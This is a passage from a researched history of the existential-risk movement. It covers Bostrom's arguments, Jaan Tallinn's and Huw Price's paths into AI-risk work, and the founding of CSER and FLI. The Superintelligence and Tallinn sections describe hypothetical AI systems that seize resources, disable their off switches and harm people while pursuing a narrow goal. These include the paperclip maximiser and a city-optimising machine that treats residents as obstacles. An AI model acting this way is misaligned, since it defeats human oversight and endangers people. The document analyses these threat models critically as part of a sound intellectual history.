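Bostrom did not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled universe would last a billion years, every year is equally valuable, and humanity has a 75 per cent chance of getting there. Raising that chance to 76 per cent increases the expected future from 750 million years to 760 million, and a delay would have to shorten the billion years by about 13 million to cancel the gain. Even cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would justify waiting about 13 years. This is why Bostrom told utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being,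 that reducing existential risk should be their first, second, third and fourth priority.

The result depends heavily on how much distant years count. For someone who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, the same percentage point is worth a delay of only about 16 months. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, with some reason, because at that rate one death today is as bad as 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

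A deeper objection is that nobody suffers the loss, because people who never exist don't miss their lives. Many philosophers think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Bostrom considered this "person-affecting" view in the same paper. Under this view, extinction is bad mainly because it would have cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives then in progress. He conceded that this loss, though terrible, is in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction is then one very important cause among several.

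Bostrom replied that some people now alive might live to enjoy the distant future. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 per cent, given how unreliable technological forecasts are, and a 1 per cent chance of living for billions of years could still be worth an enormous amount. This argument reflects his transhumanism and restores the very large stakes. But the exchange rate between delay and safety no longer holds, because a galaxy settled 10 million years late is no use to anyone alive today. Bostrom accepted that people who hold this view must balance safety against speed, because they would also die if progress took too long.

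The person-affecting view also has serious problems. Any large policy changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it poisons people in 500 years, those particular people would probably never have existed under a different policy, so it is hard to say that the policy was worse for them. Parfit worked on such puzzles for decades without finding a theory that satisfied him. The objection therefore doesn't refute Bostrom, but it shows that his sum is likely to convince mainly people who already think that a good life never lived is a loss. Later writers have mostly dropped the part about delay. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they usually use the phrase to mean the loss that extinction would cause.

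### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom also planned to include chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology in the book that became *Superintelligence*. Khatchadourian writes that many of these other problems came to seem less compelling as Bostrom worked on it. In 2002 he had ranked nanotechnology first. This is the clearest change of mind in his record, and he seems to have reached it by writing. He has not credited it to any one conversation or book.

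*Superintelligence* treats intelligence as skill at finding ways to reach a goal, which doesn't determine what the goal is. Bostrom therefore argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. His famous example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It runs a paperclip factory and keeps improving itself until it has turned the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

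He adds the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different goals give a machine some of the same reasons for action. Whether its goal is to make paperclips or prove a theorem, it will do better with more resources, better technology and nobody able to switch it off. It could therefore harm people without hating them. In 2002 Bostrom had described a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

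He also feared there might be little warning. Researchers could work for decades to build machines as intelligent as a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and feel no alarm. But the brains of a village idiot and a genius are nearly identical, so the next step, to genius, could come quickly. If learning to control such a machine takes longer than building one, people have to start on control first. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg so they can raise an owl to help them, but put off learning how to tame it.

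Both theses are weaker than they may sound. Orthogonality shows that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but not how likely that is. Its builders will choose or train its goals, so the danger depends on how badly they do it, and Bostrom's case rests on the fact that nobody knew how to do it reliably. Instrumental convergence is most worrying when more resources would always help a machine achieve its goal. A machine that only has to answer a question has less to gain from conquest. Bostrom doubted that this would make it safe, because it might seize equipment to test its answer, but that is only a possibility and doesn't follow from the thesis.

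Critics at the time mostly attacked the timing, and that criticism has aged badly. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that could write captions for pictures. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk, made a better criticism when he told Ough that AI seems to be developing as many systems, whereas Bostrom imagined a single machine that breaks out and takes over. But a world of many systems could still contain some with bad goals, and Baum allowed that Bostrom's picture might yet prove right.

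### What the dates allow

| Date | Bostrom's writing | Institutes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | *Existential Risks* | |
| 2003 | *Astronomical Waste* | |
| 2005 | Paper with Tegmark on doomsday catastrophes | FHI founded |
| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited with Milan Ćirković | |
| January 2011 | Draft of *Superintelligence* handed round at an FHI conference | |
| 2012 | *The Superintelligent Will*, an academic paper with both theses | CSER's founders go public in June |
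| Spring 2014 | | FLI launched |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | |
| 2016 | | CFI opens |
| 2022 | | XLab begins |

*Superintelligence*, often credited with starting the whole field, came out two years after CSER was founded and a few months after FLI launched, so it cannot have led anyone to found either. Of the institutes in the table, only CFI and XLab were founded late enough for the published book to have played a part.

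Bostrom's earlier writing could have mattered. Rees knew the term "existential risks" by 2006 and wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, so he certainly knew FHI's work well before CSER. But he had published his own fears in 2003, after years of talks on similar subjects, so they can hardly have come from Bostrom. The 2008 volume also has a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky, whom Jaan Tallinn met before helping to found CSER. The 2011 draft went to people at a conference in Oxford, including Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind, and Price or Tallinn might possibly have picked up its arguments from someone who had read it. But when Cambridge announced CSER in 2012, it explained the danger of AI with I. J. Good's argument from 1965.

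FHI's practical help to CSER is much better documented than the influence of any text. Sandberg recalls that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, was instrumental in setting up the Cambridge centre and became its first executive director. Without this help, CSER might have remained just a statement by three well-known people for even longer.

### Musk and other readers

Elon Musk was the reader who mattered most for the institutes' funding. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also quoted a second tweet from that day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. ABC News reported in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014)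 that he had already read the book, although the American edition was still four weeks away.

The tweets show that Musk read Bostrom and agreed with him, but not that the book changed his mind. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014), he had already invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build software with human-level abilities, and told CNBC in June, before the book came out, that AI might have a dangerous outcome. Bostrom probably gave him a better argument for a worry he already had.

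Five months after the tweets, Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety. The gift went through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose *From the New Yorker* (2015) credits FLI's conference in Puerto Rico that January with helping to launch the programme. A book, an existing worry and a meeting with the right people all came before the money, and it is unclear which of them was necessary. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the first round of grants.

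Bill Gates recommended the book too. Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In December 2015 he and Musk helped to found OpenAI, which set out to build advanced AI. Ough raises the possibility that executives like Altman would have been less aware of the power of such machines if Bostrom had described them less vividly. A reader can accept Bostrom's whole argument and conclude that he should build the machine before somebody less careful does.

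### The end of FHI and after

Bostrom's success brought FHI far more money than it could spend. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and much of it was still unspent when the institute closed on 16 April 2024. FHI's staff blamed the faculty's hiring freeze, but some former colleagues partly blamed FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management, including his neglect of relations with the university.

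In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996, in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He had learned that a critic was likely to publish it. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom told Ough that the university had denied any link between the email and FHI's closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

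His next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about a world in which superintelligence has turned out well. Some readers took it as a sign that he had become more optimistic. He told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. In 2014 it had seemed more urgent to describe the dangers than the benefits, he said, and now he wanted to describe the benefits too. According to his CV, he has been founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative since 2024. Ough thinks *Deep Utopia* may be Bostrom's last book, because books take years to write and Bostrom believes that machines with general intelligence are coming soon.

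## Jaan Tallinn: the engineer who recruited the academics

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet-calling service Skype, co-founded both CSER and FLI. He has described in unusual detail how an argument changed his mind. His fullest account, which FLI has published, is a talk he gave in January 2015 at its first conference, in Puerto Rico.

Tallinn told Edge in April 2015 that, growing up under Soviet rule, he expected to spend his life in a scientific institute working out how to kill more Americans. The Soviet Union collapsed around the time he started university. He studied theoretical physics, mainly to broaden his horizons, because he had already been programming since his schooldays. He spent a decade making computer games, then worked on the file-sharing network Kazaa and on Skype, and sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in September 2005.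 He thinks many physicists worry about existential risk because physics helps people see the world neutrally, but when he explains his own change of mind, he talks mostly about programming.

### A year of reading and a four-hour meeting

In 2007 Tallinn came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky called "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that superintelligence would end human civilisation in less than thirty years. Yudkowsky had written the first version in 1996, when he still welcomed the prospect. According to a 2018 profile in Popular Science, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn then found that Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, wrote a program to collect and order them, and spent most of a year reading them.

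Many of the posts came from *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that his program also cut off each discussion after Yudkowsky's last reply. This saved time but hid any later objections.

In the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn said he was most impressed by I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which he had learned about from Yudkowsky's posts. Yudkowsky also argued that the outcome would not be good by default, so people would have to work to make it good.

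Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in March 2009 at a café beside a Californian highway and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood" the ideas, which he said was very rare. Tallinn then wrote a $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

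According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn was a sceptic until this meeting. But *Popular Science* quotes an email he sent Yudkowsky beforehand, in which he agreed that preparing for AI smarter than humans was "one of the top tasks for humanity". The email is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. It suggests that the reading had already convinced him the danger was real, and that the meeting mostly convinced him to act.

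The Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that Tallinn had also spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to Yudkowsky and found none. The institute was trying to impress GiveWell, so it was not a neutral source, but the story fits how Tallinn says he treats arguments in general. He looks for a bug, and if he can't find one, he gives the idea some probability.

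Tallinn also had practical reasons to act. He was rich and looking for something to do after Skype. He told Edge that he is a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, and that he wanted to work where one more person would make the most difference. He didn't think he could do much about inequality or global warming, but hardly anyone was working on existential risk.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* played no part in this. Tallinn had already been giving money to the cause for nearly two years by January 2011, when he could have seen the draft at FHI's Oxford conference. He apparently attended the conference, since he quotes a talk from it.

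### Two intuitions from programming

Tallinn told his Puerto Rico audience that programmers learn from long frustration that computers do exactly what people tell them, which is almost never what people wanted. His example, borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was a self-driving car told only to get from A to B as quickly as possible. Its passengers arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters chasing them.

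Adding the speed limit to the instructions doesn't help much. Suppose the car must cover one kilometre from a standing start to a full stop, with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour. If it accelerates and brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, the trip takes about 81 seconds. If it does both about as hard as ordinary tyres allow, at 8 metres per second squared, the trip takes about 74 seconds. The program counts only time, so it makes the passengers sick to save seven seconds. The programmer could limit acceleration too, but the instructions would still allow the car to pass cyclists with a centimetre to spare. Russell's general point is that a system that pursues a goal hard will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme.

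A programmer would fix this car after one test drive. Tallinn admits in the same talk that programmers are used to stopping a program and debugging it, which makes superintelligence harder to discuss with them. Experience with computers therefore supports his claim that the first version would go wrong, but not his fear that nobody could repair it. To support that fear, he needs a further argument, such as Good's intelligence explosion or Bostrom's point, which Tallinn also made to Edge, that a capable machine would have a reason to disable its off switch.

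His other intuition is that people can trust logic. A computer can carry out a billion steps and its output will still follow from the input. Tallinn concludes that if an argument is precise enough to turn into code, at least in principle, people should judge it without regard to who made it. This mattered in Yudkowsky's case because he was self-taught and his institute belonged to neither industry nor academia.

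But a program with false inputs gives false outputs, however good its logic. The steps in an argument about future machines are also much less certain than those in a program. If an argument has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, questioned Tallinn about such steps in May 2011 (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". Karnofsky asked why engineers couldn't build a machine that only made predictions and reported them, much as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Tallinn said he hadn't considered the case Karnofsky had in mind. The next day he replied that such a machine would be unstable, because somebody could connect it to a simple program that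 acted on its answers. Karnofsky thought that wiring a car to Google Maps would be neither easy nor tempting. People have since found it easy and tempting to let AI act on its own answers, and agents that write and run code are now common.

Tallinn argued that point better, but the exchange doesn't support his view that an argument like Yudkowsky's can be checked like a program. According to *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky wrote afterwards that they disagreed mostly about philosophy and how people would behave, and hardly at all about computer science. One philosophical question was how to handle arguments that need several things to be true at once. In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute's arguments were too vague to refute sharply. Tallinn seems to have partly agreed. In Puerto Rico he urged AI safety researchers to write code and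 formal models so that people would stop mistaking their work for "post-modernist babbling".

Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, suspected that the institute's distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would turn out not to apply. Ten years later he left OpenAI to co-found the AI company Anthropic, partly because he and his colleagues thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. By then something had made him take the danger more seriously, though Tallinn had not persuaded him to do so during the call.

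### "Says who?"

After meeting Yudkowsky, Tallinn noticed that almost no influential people paid attention to such arguments. The main exception was Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who was already the Singularity Institute's biggest donor. Tallinn thought this was because many people judge an argument by the reputation of its source. He saw that he could lend the argument his own reputation and approach AI companies directly. He admits he doesn't remember making an explicit plan, so the strategy may look neater in hindsight than it was.

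Tallinn began by using his own reputation to promote the arguments, which he put into his own words and presented in talks around the world. He called this "a fairly uphill battle". When GiveWell remarked in 2011 that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the Singularity Institute, the institute's representative named Thiel and Tallinn as its two biggest endorsers.

Tallinn then met Huw Price, with whom he shared a taxi in Copenhagen, and Price introduced him to Martin Rees. The three founded CSER with nearly $200,000 in starting money from Tallinn. He told the Puerto Rico audience that this "pretty much took care of the reputational problem". Cambridge's standing, the distinguished advisers and a "strategically chosen name" made it very hard to dismiss the subject on reputation alone. He sometimes jokes that CSER's main contribution has been to provide a standard answer to the question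 "existential risks? says who?"

He was just as frank with *Popular Science*, calling climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, which CSER also works on, "gateway drugs" that might draw people in. He hoped the danger from AI would then make them stay. Tallinn does take biology seriously, and said in 2018 that synthetic biology had always been in a very close race with AI. But Rees worried most about pandemics, and the two evidently had different hopes for the centre they founded together.

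Tallinn also used the Manhattan Project to make the subject respectable. He complains that people dismiss AI safety because there have always been doomsayers, and replies that the same objection would have applied to the physicists behind LA-602, the report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The reply is fair, though he wrongly dates the report to before the first bomb test.

### Investing to be heard

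In early 2011 Tallinn walked up to Demis Hassabis after hearing him speak at a conference. The conversation led him to invest in Hassabis's company, DeepMind, and to join its board. He later invested in Vicarious for similar reasons, though he was less involved there. He said he invested in AI start-ups so he could "hang around in their kitchen" and talk about safety to anyone who would listen.

By 2015 he thought this was working. DeepMind had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and both companies had signed FLI's open letter, which called for AI to be "robust and beneficial". Signing a letter commits a company to very little, however, and Tallinn had already felt the conflict in his own position. Over lunch, Hassabis had shown him a video of DeepMind's program playing the Atari game *Breakout*. The program had learned to win by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn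 admired the achievement, but it also struck him as a toy model of how an AI disaster might begin, with a sudden ability that nobody expected.

Tallinn told Semafor that he also wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that AI companies would have investors who worried about safety. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He liked having a company focused on safety, but even then he feared that one more competitor would speed up the race. He turned down a board seat because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and make it harder to work with FLI.

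### The case for and against borrowed prestige

Tallinn accepted an argument from outside academia because he thought it should be judged on its merits. He then tried to convince others partly by associating it with a famous company and a famous university.

This is less inconsistent than it sounds. Busy people can't examine every strange theory that reaches them, and it is reasonable to filter theories partly by their source. Tallinn had read for a year and looked for rebuttals before he lent his name, so his support was some evidence for the argument. If his name got people to listen and they then checked the argument, prestige did no harm. Tallinn gave Price as an example in 2018, saying that Price had heard such arguments many times but took them seriously only when someone with a reputation for practical work in software did.

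But many people never check. A Cambridge centre would have made a bad argument sound respectable too, so a listener who accepts the danger because of CSER's advisers has learned little about whether the argument is sound. Listeners may also count the same evidence several times. A founder of Skype, a Cambridge philosopher and a Cambridge research centre all take AI risk seriously, but if Tallinn convinced Price and they then started the centre, much of that agreement comes from the year Tallinn spent reading one writer's blog posts, not from three separate judgements. Rees reached his views independently, but in 2003 they were mostly about other dangers.

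Prestige didn't persuade everyone, either. Tallinn recalled in an April 2020 Manifold interview, *Jaan Tallinn*, that he had once planned to recruit other wealthy people. Thiel told him there was no point. Tallinn went on to talk to about a thousand billionaires, by his rough count, and had "very little to show for it". Elon Musk and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz did take up the cause, but Tallinn says they did so independently of him.

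The investments are harder to defend. If DeepMind and Anthropic needed Tallinn's money or good name, he helped to build the technology he feared. If they would have raised the money anyway, he gained some access to them and did little to speed up the race, but they also had less reason to listen to him.

### What he thought later

In 2018 Tallinn said that lending his reputation seemed to have worked "pretty well". He said people could now talk about AI safety in public without being ostracised, and the field had far more talent and money, but unemployment was still the most alarming effect of AI that anyone could mention in respectable company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he said that AI researchers had been very dismissive a decade earlier, whereas capable young ones now readily accepted that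 there was a problem. Opinion probably had shifted, but it is hard to say how much Tallinn contributed, because Bostrom's book had come out in the meantime and AI had become much more powerful.

In March 2023 an open letter from FLI called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic and the other AI labs Tallinn had funded did not sign it. "Plan A failed", he told Semafor the next month, referring to his investments. He said the companies' leaders worried in private but avoided any public step that would deal with the problem. He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

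By April 2026 he had little influence left at Anthropic. He told Manifold that each investor had less of a voice as the company grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from outside the Bay Area. He called Anthropic's decision to hold back its powerful Mythos model the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies would not restrain themselves, but said he had played no direct part in it. If companies do not want to do something, he said, "I don't think I can make them". He estimated that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training, and less than $1 billion on safety research.

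He also pointed out that AI companies now have a selfish reason to talk about existential risk. Many talented engineers believe AI could become uncontrollable, so a leader who dismisses the danger finds it harder to hire them. Tallinn believes many of the leaders are sincere, but he can't always tell. He has doubts about the safety research too, because some of it has helped make AI more capable. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere", he said, meaning that he can be fairly sure of having an effect but much less sure that it is good.

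His approach has changed accordingly. When he started, he mostly supported a few small groups and tried to get universities to take the subject seriously. Later he turned to legislators, but he has made little progress with the current US administration. He now hopes to build popular demand for rules on AI, which would make it easier for politicians to act.

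## Huw Price: a taxi ride and the founding of CSER

Of the people Tallinn persuaded, Huw Price left the fullest account of how it happened, in a *New York Times* essay on 27 January 2013. Price had written about time, causation and truth, mostly in Sydney. When he met Tallinn, he was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price* page gives 2011 as the year he moved there.

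### The taxi in Copenhagen

Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen and asked what he was working on. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who thought it urgent, least of all someone with a long career in software.

Price had given a slightly stronger version of the remark two months earlier, when the University of Cambridge announced CSER. He recalled Tallinn saying that "in his pessimistic moments" he felt more likely to die from AI than from either heart disease or cancer. Each causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, so both versions imply a chance of very roughly one in five. Tallinn had given Holden Karnofsky a chance in the "double digits" in May 2011, so Price probably remembered the remark about right.

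In the same announcement, Price said that the worry intrigued him because it came from such a down-to-earth figure in the software industry, and that Tallinn's determination to act on it impressed him. Neither shows that the danger is real, and building Skype doesn't make anyone an authority on machine intelligence. But Price already knew the argument and had done nothing about it, so hearing it again would hardly have been enough. He needed a reason to think it deserved his time, and a practical man spending his own time and money on the problem was a fairly good one.

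Price and Tallinn were in Copenhagen for a conference on the nature of time, organised by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which funds physics research. FQXi lists Price on the organising committee with Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who later co-founded FLI. The meeting began on 27 August 2011 aboard a cruise ship from Bergen and moved to Copenhagen two days later. FQXi's provisional *Schedule* put Price on a panel that afternoon. It doesn't mention Tallinn, but the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder listed him among the participants in *FQXi Conference 2011* (2011), a post she published on her blog, Backreaction, when she reached Copenhagen.

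No source gives the day of the taxi ride. Price says he had to ask what Tallinn worked on, so unless he missed Tallinn's talk about AI at the conference on 30 August, the ride probably came before it.

The Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price* calls the meeting "a chance encounter". Sharing a taxi was luck, but the two men could easily have met anyway, because Price had helped to organise a conference that mixed physicists and philosophers with people interested in AI, and about 130 scientists had just spent two days together at sea.

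Hossenfelder also heard Tallinn's warning that week, but it did not persuade her. In Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), she gave three reasons. She thought AI was much further off than Tallinn believed, because the hard part would be building something that ran as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She expected intelligent machines to understand that life is precious. And she did not see why it would matter if a more intelligent species replaced humans, provided nobody suffered in the process.

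Her point about learning has held up poorly. One of her readers replied that a machine could take in Wikipedia in a few seconds, which is much closer to how AI has since developed. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is an answer to her second reason, and another reader made the same argument using the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Her third reason is about values, so no evidence about AI could settle it. Tallinn's standing in software was the same for both listeners, which suggests that standing alone wasn't enough to persuade people.

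### From Copenhagen to Cambridge

Price already knew Martin Rees, then master of Trinity College, Cambridge, who had been warning about biotechnology for years. Price thought he could help bring Rees's circle and Tallinn's together. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to thank Tallinn for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren, and introduced him to Rees.

Tallinn gave a public lecture in Cambridge on 1 February 2012. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) summarised it for the university's Centre for Science and Policy. He described a staircase on which each agent that controls the Earth's future creates the one that replaces it. Evolution produced humans, whose technology was now taking over from evolution, and the next step would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought AGI would most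 likely appear by accident, through a bug in a program, and that about 300 people in the world might be able to create it. He told this audience only that the probability was unknown but above zero, a far more cautious statement than the one he had made in the taxi.

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) dates the first plans for CSER to conversations that spring. In one, he told Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said this was why the project mattered, because that reputation might be keeping serious risks from being examined. From then on, Price says, they wanted CSER to act as a "reputational counterweight". Cambridge's name would make neglected risks more respectable to study, so that researchers could find out which ones deserved attention.

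Price wrote this ten years later, but his comments in the 2012 announcement support it. He said then that it would be "an additional danger" if the risks stayed outside serious investigation for sociological reasons, and that Cambridge could give them "academic respectability". Tallinn wanted much the same from Cambridge, though he was thinking mainly of AI.

The three founders issued their first joint statement in June 2012, and the university announced the proposed centre that November, about fifteen months after the taxi ride. Rees and Tallinn had both been worried for years, so Price's main contribution was to introduce them. They might have met without him, since Tallinn was lecturing in Cambridge that winter, but it is unclear whether Tallinn would have been there if he had not known Price.

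### The argument Price made his own

Price's essay also contains an argument that doesn't depend on Tallinn's standing. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence under tight limits. For example, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain has to run on the energy in food. He compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji, a peak that has stayed about the same height for thousands of years. Humans dominate the planet because they live on this peak. But machines don't have the same limits, so technology may soon raise a higher peak.

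The biology is sound. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, about three million times slower than light. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. It would be a strange coincidence if the best possible intelligence were one that fits inside a human skull. But extra power may not always produce much more intelligence, and machines face some limits too, such as the months a drug trial takes no matter how clever its designer is.

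If peak human intelligence has hardly changed for thousands of years, it can't explain why people's control over nature has grown so much in the last three hundred, so Price's claim that human success depends on it needs qualifying. Much of that growth comes from passing on what earlier generations learned, and Price allows that cultural inheritance may play a part. A brilliant person who grew up alone in a forest would dominate nothing. A single clever machine might be just as weak, but today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers can also copy what one system has learned to thousands of others, so culture is unlikely to protect people for long.

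Price's claim that technology may bypass the limits of biology was speculative in 2013 and looks much stronger in late 2026. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at some visual puzzles that people find easy. In Price's metaphor, the new peak has a different shape from the old one, a possibility he allowed for by writing about the mountain's shape as well as its height.

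Even if all this is right, it shows only that people could lose their dominant position, not that they would come to harm. To argue that they might be harmed, Price compares them to gorillas, which he says are dying out because humans control the environment to suit themselves. He made a similar comparison in Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), where he warned that computers might direct resources towards their own goals. Unlike gorillas, which did not design humans, people can try to choose their machines' goals, so the danger depends on how badly they choose. Price gave Sergay the example of a machine that is asked to make a city run efficiently and identifies the residents as an obstacle.

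### Two replies to sceptics

Many readers in 2013 doubted that machines would ever be as intelligent as people. One of Price's two replies was that the brain is a physical object, so people can study it and, in principle, copy it. He and Tallinn had similarly written in the 2012 announcement that biology had already got "dumb matter" to think in a container the size of a skull.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible, but it doesn't help predict when machine intelligence will arrive. Birds had been flying for millions of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Price was right that a machine could do such things, but engineers didn't need to copy the brain in any detail, and modern AI uses networks that only loosely resemble it.

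His other reply was that doubters should say where on the scale of animal intelligence machines will stop. If a machine can match a mouse, why not a dog, and if a dog, why not a chimpanzee or a person? CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012) quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who suggested that machines wouldn't stop at the human level either. He answered "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people.

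Animals do not form a single scale of intelligence, and machines fit on one even less well. By 2013 a computer could beat any human at chess but could not have found its way around an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a cat. A sceptic could therefore, without being evasive, refuse to say where on the scale machines would stop. Price later gave Sergay a better version of the argument. People had objected that he was founding a centre on intelligence without defining it, and his advice was to forget what intelligence is and "think about what intelligence does". One can then ask which human jobs machines will never be able to do, and that list has shrunk steadily.

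Both replies shift the burden of proof to the sceptic, and not everyone accepted that. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, responded to the essay within days. He wrote that he had been toiling for months on an AI algorithm and was "not remotely worried". His experience is the reverse of the evidence that had impressed Price in the taxi, because Dechter worked directly on AI and saw no cause for concern. But it was evidence about how hard AI was in 2013 and could not show how long that would last.

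### "Naught to 10 percent"

In the essay, Price said he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. But he also saw no good reason to be confident that people would come through the change in reasonable shape, and he thought this was enough to justify concern.

Around 2017, Price told Sergay that he put the risk this century from AI and from synthetic biology each at "naught to 10 percent". He called this a rough guess, based mostly on talking to people who knew much more than he did. "I'm not an expert, I'm a philosopher", he added. He also called both risks "certainly non negligible", which is hard to reconcile with a range that begins at zero. Perhaps he meant only that he could not rule out a figure as high as 10 percent.

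Price counts a collapse that sends civilisation back to the dark ages as existential, even if humanity might one day recover. His range therefore covers some disasters that Bostrom's definition would leave out. Because he took his estimate largely from others, it adds little independent support to theirs.

Price said that AI worried him more than synthetic biology when he thought about his grandchildren. He expected synthetic biology to bring mostly benefits, with a small chance of disaster. With AI he saw a good chance of something wonderful and a good chance of something terrible, but not much in between. He traced this idea to a joke by I. J. Good. Good took £100 billion as the economic value of John Maynard Keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "mega-Keynes", although "the sign is uncertain".

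Price described his role as an "enabler". He did not work on AI or biology but tried to bring together the people who did, along with lawyers, policymakers and companies. He helped to found CSER, and later CFI, in this way. His confidence therefore depended on whom he chose to listen to, and they didn't all agree. He told Sergay that Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science who supported both centres, thought AGI unlikely in this century or the next, while some technologists expected it within 30 years. Price thought it sensible to prepare for the shorter estimate, because preparing too early would do much less harm than preparing too late.

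### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

Much of what Price has written since then grew out of his exchange with Rees about "flakey" subjects. In 2015 CSER applied to the Templeton World Charity Foundation for money for a five-part project, one part of which dealt with the culture of science. In 2017 CSER held a workshop at Trinity with speakers it called mavericks, who talked about working on controversial subjects such as nanotechnology risk and geoengineering. One of them worked on cold fusion, which had become Price's favourite example.

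In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a table-top experiment had produced more heat than chemistry could explain. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode, which absorbs deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing. Nuclei repel each other, so fusion normally needs temperatures like those inside the Sun. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the heat, and within months most physicists had dismissed the claim.

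Price thinks cold fusion then fell into a "reputation trap". Scientists regard it as pseudoscience because the attempts to reproduce it in 1989 failed, so they ignore new results. Anyone who takes those results seriously risks being taken for a crank, so few people examine them.

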